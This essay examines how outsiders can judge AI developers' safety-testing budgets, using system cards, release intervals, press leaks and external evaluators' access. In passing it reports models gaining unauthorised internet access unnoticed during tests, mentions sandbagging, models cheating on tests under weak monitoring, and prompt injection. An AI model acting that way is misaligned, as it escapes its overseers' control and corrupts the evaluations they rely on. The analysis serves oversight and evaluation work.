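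OpenAI's Astra card describes new alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use, then wider use by staff as a coding agent, but it doesn't say when any of these began. A revision on 9 September identified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training, so at least those tests must date from the last part of the model's development. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to its Risk Report of August 2026, which helps to date some of the company's reasoning but not the tests.

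A model's name is not enough to identify the version that was tested. Developers can disclose the version, as Anthropic did when it listed the four versions in its Opus 4.6 check. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes two ways of deploying the model, one of them with a single agent, so a reader would also need to know which one the testers used. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions of them, so part of any difference in scores between two cards may be unrelated to the new model.

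A developer may also have a good reason to rely on earlier tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons partly from Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed and considered at least as capable overall. That would make a short testing window less worrying.

The number of runs is sometimes hidden in the statistics. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for some of its jailbreak tests, and an outsider can use an interval to estimate how many attempts lie behind a score. If *p* is the success rate and *h* is half the width of the interval, the number of attempts is roughly:

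*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *h*²

A score of 90%, give or take 3 percentage points, implies about 384 attempts. With a margin of 1 point, it would imply about 3,457. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, and it works badly for scores very close to 0% or 100%. It also doesn't measure how much work each attempt took. The 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation ran automatically, so a dozen expert attempts to break a safeguard could have taken more staff time.

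Outsiders can find omitted tests by comparing a card with the one before it. For Astra, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page try to take over a model. It said that recent models had saturated these tests, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Dropping a saturated test saves effort and loses little, provided that a harder one replaces it. OpenAI ran other prompt-injection tests on Astra, but the model scored 99.99% on one group of them. If OpenAI drops that group next, outsiders should check for a replacement before concluding that it has reduced its testing.

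A system card's wording can also leave open whether the developer ran tests it didn't report. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card", which could be true whether or not Anthropic ran others.

Cards change after publication, so saving a copy on release day is worthwhile. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised the Astra card on three dates. It removed a chart it thought was confusing and corrected health scores that came from a wrongly configured test. thezvi noticed that OpenAI also softened a passage about AI self-improvement on the day it released GPT-6.2. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 contains a correction of a tenth of a percentage point to one score, and a link to a report on sabotage risk that Anthropic published at least four days after the card. An outsider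 can't tell from this whether the company's leaders had the sabotage findings when they approved the release.

Corrections to a published document are weak evidence that testing was hurried, because a company that keeps a public change log will appear to make more mistakes than one that replaces the file without comment.

### Release intervals

When cards contain no testing dates, the time between releases is only a rough substitute. OpenAI released major models on 11 December 2025 and on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April, 9 July, 3 September and 17 November 2026. The intervals were 56, 28, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days. The first three average 44 days and the last three 69, so on this measure OpenAI gave its later models more time.

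That conclusion would be as poorly supported as a claim of a cut. The last interval includes the 11-day halt and the abandoned GPT-6.1 release. The count of 77 days before 9 July leaves out the GPT-5.6 preview, which had begun by 29 June. Using the preview date instead shortens the interval before GPT-5.6 to at most 67 days and lengthens the one before Astra to at least 66, which almost eliminates the apparent drop from 77 days to 56.

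The intervals between releases also depend on which releases one chooses to count. OpenAI issued new versions of GPT-5.6 in August, between the July and September releases. Later in the same month as Astra, it described the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, and it added them to the Astra card on 22 September. It then published an update to both on 7 October. Counting the 22 September and 7 October dates splits the 75 days between Astra and GPT-6.2 into intervals of 19, 15 and 41 days. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of recent cards, has more entries, including GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra.

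A more basic problem is that developers work on several models at once. A company could release a model every 30 days and test each one for 60 days by always having two in testing. It could also release a model every 60 days and test each for only five. Over a long, steady period, the relationship is:

average testing window = average release interval × average number of models in testing

This is a form of Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. With releases 56 days apart, the average testing window is 112 days if two models are usually in testing and 56 days if there is usually one. If testers have a model only a quarter of the time, the average window is 14 days. So the interval alone sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for testing time. Some of OpenAI's testing windows almost certainly overlapped in August 2026, when it was assessing Astra and releasing new versions of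 GPT-5.6.

Google's smaller models show why a shorter interval may also be harmless. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index, dates the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash 19 May, 3.6 Flash 21 July, 3.7 Flash 13 August and 3.8 Flash 2 September. The intervals between these cards fell from 63 days to 23 and then 20. But the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the previous card for acceptable uses and more on the model's limitations, which suggests a fairly small update. If the models were very similar, Google could reasonably have reused tasks and human baselines, and some earlier results might still have applied.

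Release intervals are better for deciding which releases to investigate. A sudden drop in the interval between two models with very different abilities is a good reason to ask the developer when testing began and how many models its staff were testing at the time.

### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. By 9 April it had still not published a system card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager".

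Google explained that it published full safety information less often than it released models. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it promised a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next one due after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google later published that report as *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

This explains the timing of the paperwork, but it doesn't show whether Google had finished its tests in March. That matters because people were already using the preview, and a dangerous capability can do as much harm in a preview as in a finished product. A late card is equally consistent with finishing the tests before release but writing them up slowly, and with releasing the model first and testing it afterwards. The best way to tell which happened is to check which version the card covers, because results for a version that didn't exist on release day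 must have come later.

The once-per-family rule could leave gaps too. The same expert worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. Google has since published many more cards, and its index lists 16 Gemini model cards dated 2026. It put its severe-risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so anyone who read only the model card could wrongly conclude that Google had left those tests out.

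The date on a model card can be that of an update, not of first publication. Google's index gives one date per card, and every dated entry is an update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, which would make the card seem three months late instead of three weeks. The card for Gemini 4 Argon, a newer flagship model, is dated 13 October 2026, and 9to5Google reported the model's announcement on 30 September. Google may have published the card 13 days late, or published it on time and changed it later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is just as ambiguous because it was "last updated" on 20 August 2025, about six weeks after the model's launch. Archived copies of the page can sometimes show when a card first appeared.

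When a developer never publishes a card for a model, how it classifies the model is often part of the reason. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because it didn't consider the model a frontier model. Google's index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released it only as an experimental model. Either reason could justify less testing, particularly if a stronger model had already passed the same tests, but outsiders can't tell from these reasons how much testing the company did. Some developers are now legally required to publish, which may make these classifications more important.

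### What reporting standards ask for

Researchers have proposed standards that would make cards easier to compare. One is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, a developer should explain what danger a test measures, how many questions it contains and how graders scored the answers. The developer should also identify the version tested and how it relates to the released model, describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, and give the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. For comparisons with people, it should describe who took part and how they performed.

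A card that followed STREAM would fill two of the five rows in the table above, the checkpoint and the number of runs. STREAM also covers a small part of the testing window, the time staff had to consider the results before deployment. This matters because late findings can't affect the decision. But a developer could comply with the standard without revealing when testing began or how many staff hours the testing took. It could also cut its cyber tests and still comply, since the standard doesn't cover them.

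Audit cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues in 2025, are broader. They record who carried out an evaluation, what it covered, which methods and resources the evaluators had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. Time, staff and computing power would fit under resources. The format would also help readers notice a conflict of interest, such as a developer's control over what its evaluators may publish. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds and how much access they had to the model.

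The clearest proposal for reporting testing time covers external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues treat the length of the evaluation period as a separate part of access, with categories that range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. A developer could name its category in one sentence without disclosing anything commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues also discuss AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of an external evaluation, but it requires "sufficient technical access" to the model, which is harder to check than a number of days. Neither proposal would reveal how long the developer's own staff spent on testing.

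A developer could close most of these gaps by publishing half a page. Alongside its figures for staff time and computing power, it would give the six dates, the number of days testers had with the final checkpoint, and which tests it had dropped since the previous model and why.

Readers would still have to trust the developer's figures. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want independent auditors to be able to interview staff and see governance records and data on how a company allocates computing power. An auditor with that access could check a published testing window against the company's own records.

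## Weighing what employees and reporters say

Few outsiders have that kind of access, so much of what the public knows about testing inside a developer comes from employees and testers who talk to reporters. They can reveal things that no system card contains, such as a manager's reason for refusing a request. But readers rarely know who these people are or what they saw firsthand. Four press reports about OpenAI, published between July 2024 and November 2026, vary widely in how much they reveal about its evaluation budget.

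### Questions to ask of a leak

1. How many people made the claim, and could they have learned it from one another?
2. Were they employees, contractors or outside testers?
3. Did they take part in the testing, or only hear about it?
4. Did the reporter see documents, or rely on people's memories?
5. Which model and which tests does the claim concern?
6. What is the comparison with?
7. What did the company answer, and what did it leave undisputed?

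These questions work best on one claim at a time, because an article can cite ten people for a general complaint and one person for its most striking detail. Even ten sources may count as only one if they all heard the same manager at the same meeting. A source's job also limits what they can know. Outside testers know how many days they had, but usually not what the company's staff did beforehand.

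Documents show what people wrote at the time, before later events could affect their memories, but they can still mislead if the reporter saw only part of an exchange. The most useful part of a company's response is often what it concedes. If the company answers a specific claim with a general statement about taking safety seriously, that is only a slight reason to believe the claim, since companies also decline to discuss claims that are false.

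### Eight people on the testing of o3

The best-known leak about testing time is the Financial Times report of April 2025, by Cristina Criddle. Goldbach (2025), in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, reproduces its text. It concerns o3, a model designed for complex reasoning that OpenAI was about to release, and it contains at least six claims with different support:

| Claim | Basis in the article | OpenAI's reply |
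|---|---|---|
| Tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources | Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing | It balances speed and thoroughness well |
| Some testers had less than a week for o3 | People familiar with the matter, number not given | Automation and other efficiencies had shortened its tests |
| Testers had six months for GPT-4 | People familiar with the matter, number not given | None reported |
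| Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months | One person who tested GPT-4 | None reported |
| OpenAI tested earlier checkpoints, not the final models | OpenAI's own safety reports; one former technical employee called it bad practice | The checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models |
| OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older model to look for dangerous abilities | OpenAI's published results; comment from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher | No agreed method exists, and its own is the best it can do |

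The eight people support only the first row for certain. Criddle doesn't say how many were employees and how many worked for outside groups. Some of the testimony is first-hand, because the article quotes one person who was testing o3 at the time and another who had tested GPT-4. The article mentions no internal documents and gives no figures for staff or computing power, so "less thorough" is the sources' judgement.

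Two things make the claim about time more believable. The sources said OpenAI might release o3 the following week, and it did, on 16 April. More importantly, OpenAI accepted that its tests took less time than before and disputed only what this meant. A few days later, a spokesperson suggested that it wasn't fair to describe the testing as reduced, which fits OpenAI's earlier answer if the spokesperson meant the amount of work rather than the time. This evidence doesn't show whether automation made up for the lost time.

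OpenAI probably did give at least some testers much less time with o3 than with GPT-4. But "six months" and "less than a week" aren't directly comparable, because the o3 figure describes the testers with the least time, while the GPT-4 figure seems to cover the whole period before release. The article doesn't say whether anyone tested GPT-4 continuously for six months, or whether that period included time for fixing what the testers found. A fair comparison would use the same testers, looking for the same danger in each model.

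The remark about GPT-4's dangerous capabilities is only one person's recollection, but it is probably the article's strongest argument against a very short testing window. If testers needed two months to find something, a team with six days could miss it. How far this applies to o3 depends on why the discovery took so long. If testers spent the two months building tools, a later team with those tools could have found the capability sooner. But nobody can prepare a test for a danger they haven't thought of, so if testers came across it by trying odd things for weeks, even a prepared team might need just as long.

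### Checkpoints and fine-tuned models

Outsiders can check the complaint about checkpoints against published documents that don't depend on the people who spoke to the Financial Times. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* lists a near-final checkpoint among the versions tested and warns that results for the production model may vary. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi concluded from the o1 card that its data did not reflect the version OpenAI released.

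This supports the claim that OpenAI tested earlier versions, but not the implication that their differences from the released model mattered. OpenAI could settle whether they did by repeating a sample of the tests on the released model and publishing both sets of scores. Late training may hardly affect the results if it only changes the model's tone, but an earlier hacking score could be too low if that training improves the model's tool use.

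Waiting to test the final version of a model, rather than an earlier checkpoint, can leave testers with less time. If a near-final version is ready 40 days before release and the final one only 8 days before, testers who wait for the final version lose 32 days. Unless the developer delays the release, its best option is probably to run most of its tests on the earlier version and repeat the most important ones on the final model. Critics who want long tests of the final version are in effect asking for a later release.

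The complaint about fine-tuning differs because it concerns work that OpenAI had promised. Fine-tuning means training a model further on specialised data, for example on viruses, to see how much it could help someone who wanted to misuse it. This work needs outside experts, new data, engineers and computing power. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, o3-mini's safety report gives such a result only for GPT-4o, an older model. Adler argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that there is limited evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI might have done the work without publishing it, but that would be an odd choice for a company under criticism for leaving it out.

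Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported Adler's observation that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. For an outsider, this is firmer evidence of a reduction than the figures for testing time, because anyone can compare the two versions. But the reduction is in what OpenAI committed to do, and OpenAI may already have been doing little of that testing.

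### Tracing a claim to the original report

Other outlets soon repeated the Financial Times report, and some details changed. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), a summary dated 11 April, keeps to the contrast between months and days. The Decoder writes that testers had just days for o3, while the original attributes the shortest period only to "some testers". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in different words from the original. It also turns the specific complaint about fine-tuning into a claim that OpenAI no longer tests rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

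The three later articles rely on the first, so the number of sources is still eight, and the four articles are not separate confirmations by four newsrooms. Syndicated copies, which other newspapers print under licence, usually keep the original wording and are a good substitute when the original is behind a paywall.

### One week for GPT-4o

Nine months before the o3 report, the Washington Post described the testing of GPT-4o in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May 2024 launch date. The tests took one week. A member of the company's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed this and admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was long enough to complete the tests.

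This is the best evidence of a short testing window in any of the four reports, because the critics and the company's representative agree on the model, the tests and the number of days. They disagree about whether a week was enough.

Some details in the representative's account support the company's side. The team held practice runs for a few weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, company leaders also agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming, so the findings could have changed the decision. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

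The article's most quotable detail, that OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began, is weaker evidence. One source took it as proof that the process had failed. The invitation shows that managers expected the model to pass, but many of the unhappy employees expected that too, and OpenAI could still have canceled the party. The article also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work. He had resigned in February 2024, so he can't have seen the final tests of GPT-4o as an employee.

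GPT-4o also shows how much the choice of baseline can affect an apparent cut. The two and a half months that miclchen reports for outside testers and the single week that OpenAI's own team spent on its tests for catastrophic risks can both be correct. Set against the six months for GPT-4, one figure implies a fall of 58% and the other a fall of 96%. The choice matters even more for the change from GPT-4o to o3:

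| GPT-4o figure | Shortest reported time for o3 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| About 75 days (outside testers) | Less than 7 days | Down more than 90% |
| 7 days (OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks) | Less than 7 days | Possibly down by as little as a day |

The Financial Times doesn't say which testers had less than a week, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. If they were OpenAI's own staff, much of the decline in testing time since GPT-4 had already happened by May 2024. Either way, OpenAI had told the Washington Post that it would allow more time in future, but the people who spoke to the Financial Times described no improvement.

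### Emails about monitoring

The New York Times report of 29 September 2026 drew on messages as well as people's accounts. DT Next carried the full text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) names the reporters as Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns about poor monitoring of the company's newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, no further security measures followed.

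The support for these statements varies. The reporters saw messages containing the warning, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees. The article only paraphrases the executives' answer, so readers can't tell whether the executives rejected a particular proposal or made a general remark about deadlines. The article also says the executives ignored the two employees, but if the executives replied, they overruled the employees rather than ignoring them. That is arguably worse, because it means the executives had considered the warning.

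The messages are strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew about the concern over supervision before the July attack. They don't establish how much monitoring there was, but OpenAI's review of its records in September supports the employees, because it found cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to the internet without anyone noticing. It is less clear that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack, because the article doesn't describe what they proposed.

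The emails contain much less about testing time. The article gives no start date, number of days or earlier model for comparison, and it doesn't name the models or the tests. The executives' answer shows that the release date put pressure on testing, but they could have written the same thing in the second week of a three-week test or in the fourth month of one that was running late. The emails therefore don't prove that OpenAI had cut its testing window.

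Better monitoring may slow the tests down, so a developer with a fixed release date has a reason to skip it. Poor monitoring can make the results less reliable, since a model may get a good score by cheating unnoticed. An outsider could learn more by asking when the employees sent the emails, which tests they meant, and how many days the extra monitoring would have added.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company was committed to safety, took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for them. He added that it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In the comments the Times reported, he did not deny the email exchange. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its choice of emphasis carefully. The lawsuit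 is a weak reason to doubt that the emails exist, though, because OpenAI could easily have said if they didn't exist.

The same article contains a counterexample. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns raised by its own researchers. Staff warnings could evidently stop a release by then, though only after the July attack had drawn worldwide attention.

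### Warnings from before ChatGPT

Reuters reported on 3 November 2026 that OpenAI employees had warned the company's leaders and board before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The full text, in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, is mostly about information security, so it is weak evidence that poor testing went back years. Five people said that outsiders, including foreign governments, could have obtained OpenAI's technical secrets too easily, partly because anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects.

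These people were describing events from about four years earlier. After talking with management, some employees believed that it cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Their impression is evidence of how the talks went, but not of how long anyone tested ChatGPT.

Only one part of the report is closely related to safety evaluation. Three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers test new models. OpenAI replied that it "now" conducts regular reviews, which does not dispute the claim about the past. Both this claim and the New York Times emails concern the safety of the test environment, so it would be misleading to list either report as evidence for shorter tests.

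The Reuters report also contains a claim of increased effort that outsiders can partly check. One person said that in August 2026 OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) notes that, the day before the Reuters report, OpenAI had announced that 25% of its product engineers took part in a recent security effort. The two statements probably describe the same thing, so Reuters' source seems well informed. But "took part" could mean an afternoon or two months, and the work was on computer security, not safety evaluation.

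### Why leaks are an uneven sample

All four reports are about OpenAI, perhaps partly because it has had more problems. The New York Times says it focuses on OpenAI because of the number and seriousness of the known incidents involving the company's models, but adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar ones. The number of leaks also depends on what a company's employees risk by talking and how many reporters are asking.

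Confidentiality terms can make it risky for employees to speak. In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees called for more protection for whistleblowers. *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024), a New York Times account carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would not take the shares away.

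Employees who own shares have a reason to keep quiet even without such an agreement. A damaging story could lower the value of their shares, especially if the company is preparing to go public, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026.

Fear of dismissal most affects current staff, who know the most about current tests. Several OpenAI employees supported the 2024 letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. Some staff now have legal protection, but it doesn't guarantee them future work in a small industry. Outside testers have a similar problem because developers choose whether to give them access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on a company's "good side".

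The same pressures can silence people who would defend a company. When Fortune covered OpenAI's new framework in 2025, a safety researcher outside the company defended its decision to stop treating persuasion as a risk that needs testing before release. He asked for anonymity because his employer didn't allow him to speak without permission. The OpenAI representative who called GPT-4o's week of testing sufficient was anonymous too. If people with a complaint are more willing to break such rules than people without one, leaks will make testing look worse than it is.

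Some people who speak out have personal grievances, perhaps after a lost argument or an unhappy departure. A grievance affects which facts they mention, but it doesn't make those facts false, and they may have learned them through losing an argument about safety. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content, so the critics were a minority. That is some evidence about morale but hardly any about testing, because most employees don't work on evaluations and may know no more about them than outsiders do.

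The same critics also tend to reappear. Kokotajlo helped organise the 2024 letter and commented in both the Financial Times report and the New York Times report of 2026. He had left OpenAI by June 2024, so he can't have seen the later tests as an employee. His comments in 2025 were about the lack of regulation, so he isn't another witness to shorter tests.

Press attention widens the differences between companies. A reporter who has written one story about OpenAI has contacts there for the next, and employees who see a colleague speak safely may follow. One current and one former Google DeepMind employee signed the 2024 letter, compared with nine signatories from OpenAI. Friends and colleagues often recruit one another for such letters, so the difference does not show that OpenAI tested its models less carefully.

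For these reasons, silence is weak evidence that testing was adequate. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that adequate and inadequate testing are equally likely at two companies. Employees at one often talk to reporters, while employees at the other rarely do. With invented chances of a leak, the outsider's view would change like this:

| | Talkative company | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak if testing is inadequate | 30% | 5% |
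| Chance of a leak if testing is adequate | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that testing is adequate, after no leak | 56% | 51% |
| Chance that testing is adequate, after a leak | 25% | 17% |

Hearing nothing from the quiet company raises the chance that its testing is adequate by only one percentage point. A leak there would be more informative than one at the talkative company, because in this example complaints are especially rare there when testing is adequate. The real chances are unknown, but silence is weak evidence of adequate testing wherever reporters never hear about most inadequate testing.

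If a reporter had contacted twenty people who tested a model and all of them had said they had enough time, that would be stronger evidence. Reporters seldom publish such results, so anyone who wants them will probably have to ask the testers directly.

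## What outside testers can see

External evaluators know first-hand when their access began and ended, the label on the version they tested, how many requests they could send, and whether anyone at the developer answered their questions. An evaluator that reports having had eight days of access probably has the login records to prove it.

An outside evaluator has to take much on trust. It usually can't see when the developer's own staff began testing, how many of them took part, or whether the people who approved the release had read the evaluator's findings. It also can't be fully sure which model it is testing, because the developer controls the connection through which it sends prompts. After the release, it could send the same prompts to the public version and compare the answers, but a difference could come from new filters or from a different model.

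A short external testing window doesn't show that internal testing was short. Suppose a developer's staff test successive checkpoints for ten weeks, and outside evaluators get only the final one, for the last six days. The evaluators would be right to complain, but the developer's own testing lasted more than ten times as long. External testing can also last longer than internal testing. Outside testers apparently had two and a half months with GPT-4o, while OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks took one week, so a reader who judged the length of those tests by the external window would have overestimated it about tenfold.

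A developer might give outside evaluators less time so that its own staff can do more testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees have to set up safeguards for external evaluators and oversee their work, which a company with few specialists may struggle to do. But external access matters however much testing the developer does itself, because the length of that access limits what independent evaluators can find before a release.

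### Access periods since 2025

Evaluators don't report their access in a standard way. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple agent software. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, gives exact dates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided but doesn't give a number of days. Charnock and colleagues take their figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives the number of days spent investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the length of the newest project.

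| Evaluator | Subject | Reported period | Depth of access or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3, 2025 | "Relatively short" | Simple agent software |
| Apollo Research and AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week | To check |
| METR | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 2026 | 16 February to 16 March | Most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | To check | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and unedited reasoning; OpenAI had to approve the post |
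| Two METR staff and another researcher | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Six days on site, over three visits | Too much material to read without AI agents |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI's models, announced November 2026 | Four months | Agreed topics only |

The periods are for different jobs, so their apparent increase in length isn't a like-for-like comparison. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, had less than a week to test one model that was about to be released. METR's 28 days covered four companies, or a week each if its staff divided the time evenly and worked on one company at a time. The four-month project isn't a test before a particular release.

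Length, depth and restrictions have also changed separately. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, which can show that a model is failing a test on purpose. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything. METR's February to March report was better on this point because it stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

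Charnock and colleagues also found in January 2026 that access varied. Some recent evaluations had run longer and included access to the model's reasoning, while other evaluators still got days instead of weeks. Whether outside testers are getting more or less access therefore depends on which testers and which kind of access.

### Eight days under a usage cap

The number of days can overstate how much testing an evaluator can do, particularly on the shared, rate-limited connections that Axios described in July 2026. Axios didn't report how many testers were getting days instead of weeks, or from which developers, so the testers' accounts can't establish a trend at any one company. But we can work out how much testing they would lose on a shared connection.

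Suppose an evaluator has 200 hacking tasks and wants the model to try each one ten times. Each attempt uses 2 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure usage, so the full set needs 4 billion. Four evaluators equally share a connection that the developer limits to 400 million tokens a day, and the testing window is eight days.

| | Shared by four evaluators | One evaluator alone |
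|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day for this evaluator | 100 million | 400 million |
| Attempts in eight days | 400 | 1,600 |
| Attempts per task | 2 | 8 |
| Days needed for the full set | 40 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one success on a task the model solves 10% of the time | 19% | 57% |

The last row is the chance of at least one success, 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where *n* is the number of attempts per task. With all ten attempts, that chance would be 65%. An evaluator who shares the connection would record a complete failure on about four out of five such tasks. That could be a serious mistake, because a real attacker might be able to keep trying until the model succeeded.

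In this example, an evaluator with sole use of the connection can do as much testing in eight days as one sharing it can do in 32. If a developer doubled the testing window and halved the cap, its evaluators could run exactly as many attempts as before. The cap also limits testing more when tasks are longer. If each attempt needed 4 million tokens, an evaluator sharing the connection could try each task only once. Comparing two access periods therefore requires knowing what the caps were and whether the testers reached them.

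A higher cap can't fully make up for lost days, though, because evaluators still need time to read transcripts, repair broken tasks and follow up on anything strange.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and the expense of building harder tests all result from developers granting access voluntarily. If he is right, the vagueness of the complaints is unsurprising, and evaluators' published reports may also be milder than their private opinions.

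### Proposals for deeper access

More days and a higher cap would let evaluators send more prompts, but they need other kinds of access to answer some questions. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can send prompts, read the answers, and see minimal information about the model. The middle level adds substantial information and a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. At the highest level, the evaluator can examine all the internals, train the model further, and see comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested it.

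They suggest that the lowest level may be enough for a minor update, the middle one for a significant jump in capabilities, and the highest for a much larger jump or a release decision that depends on the results. This is sensible, but somebody, usually the developer, has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluation.

Deeper access can sometimes save time. To learn how often a model would give a dangerous one-word answer, testers without it can ask a thousand times and count, while testers who can see the model's output probabilities need to ask only once. This saves much less time on a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of words and actions. Testers with permission to fine-tune the model could also run tests on the fine-tuned version, which OpenAI's framework stopped requiring in 2025.

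Access to a developer's internal results and methods is more useful for judging its evaluation budget than access to the model. An evaluator who saw those results and methods could say whether the company's own testing looked thorough, which prompting the model would not reveal.

The main objection is security. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and those who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. The demand on staff time may be harder to avoid, particularly if the employees who help the evaluators also run the internal tests.

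Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. They define four levels of assurance, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

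Investigating a suspected budget cut would probably require an audit at the second level or above, because staffing and testing time are facts about the company rather than the model. Even then, the audit might not apply to the next model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and a new testing schedule could invalidate those assumptions. They also want standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

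Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, which all stand to gain from better access. This is a reason to be careful with their view of how much access is necessary, but they are also well placed to know what evaluators have lacked.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers also need access earlier. It says that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. On this view, even a long testing window just before release would not be enough, and evaluators need to work inside the company while it trains and uses its models.

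### What a reviewer can say about thin evidence

An evaluator with too little time or information can still publish something useful by describing the limits of its evidence. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 transcripts, drawn at random from 2,000, and finds no misbehaviour. If 5% of the 2,000 contained misbehaviour, the reviewer would still have a 36% chance of drawing 20 clean ones. The reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 14%, but not that it is close to zero. If the developer chose the 20 transcripts, the reviewer can't give such a limit.

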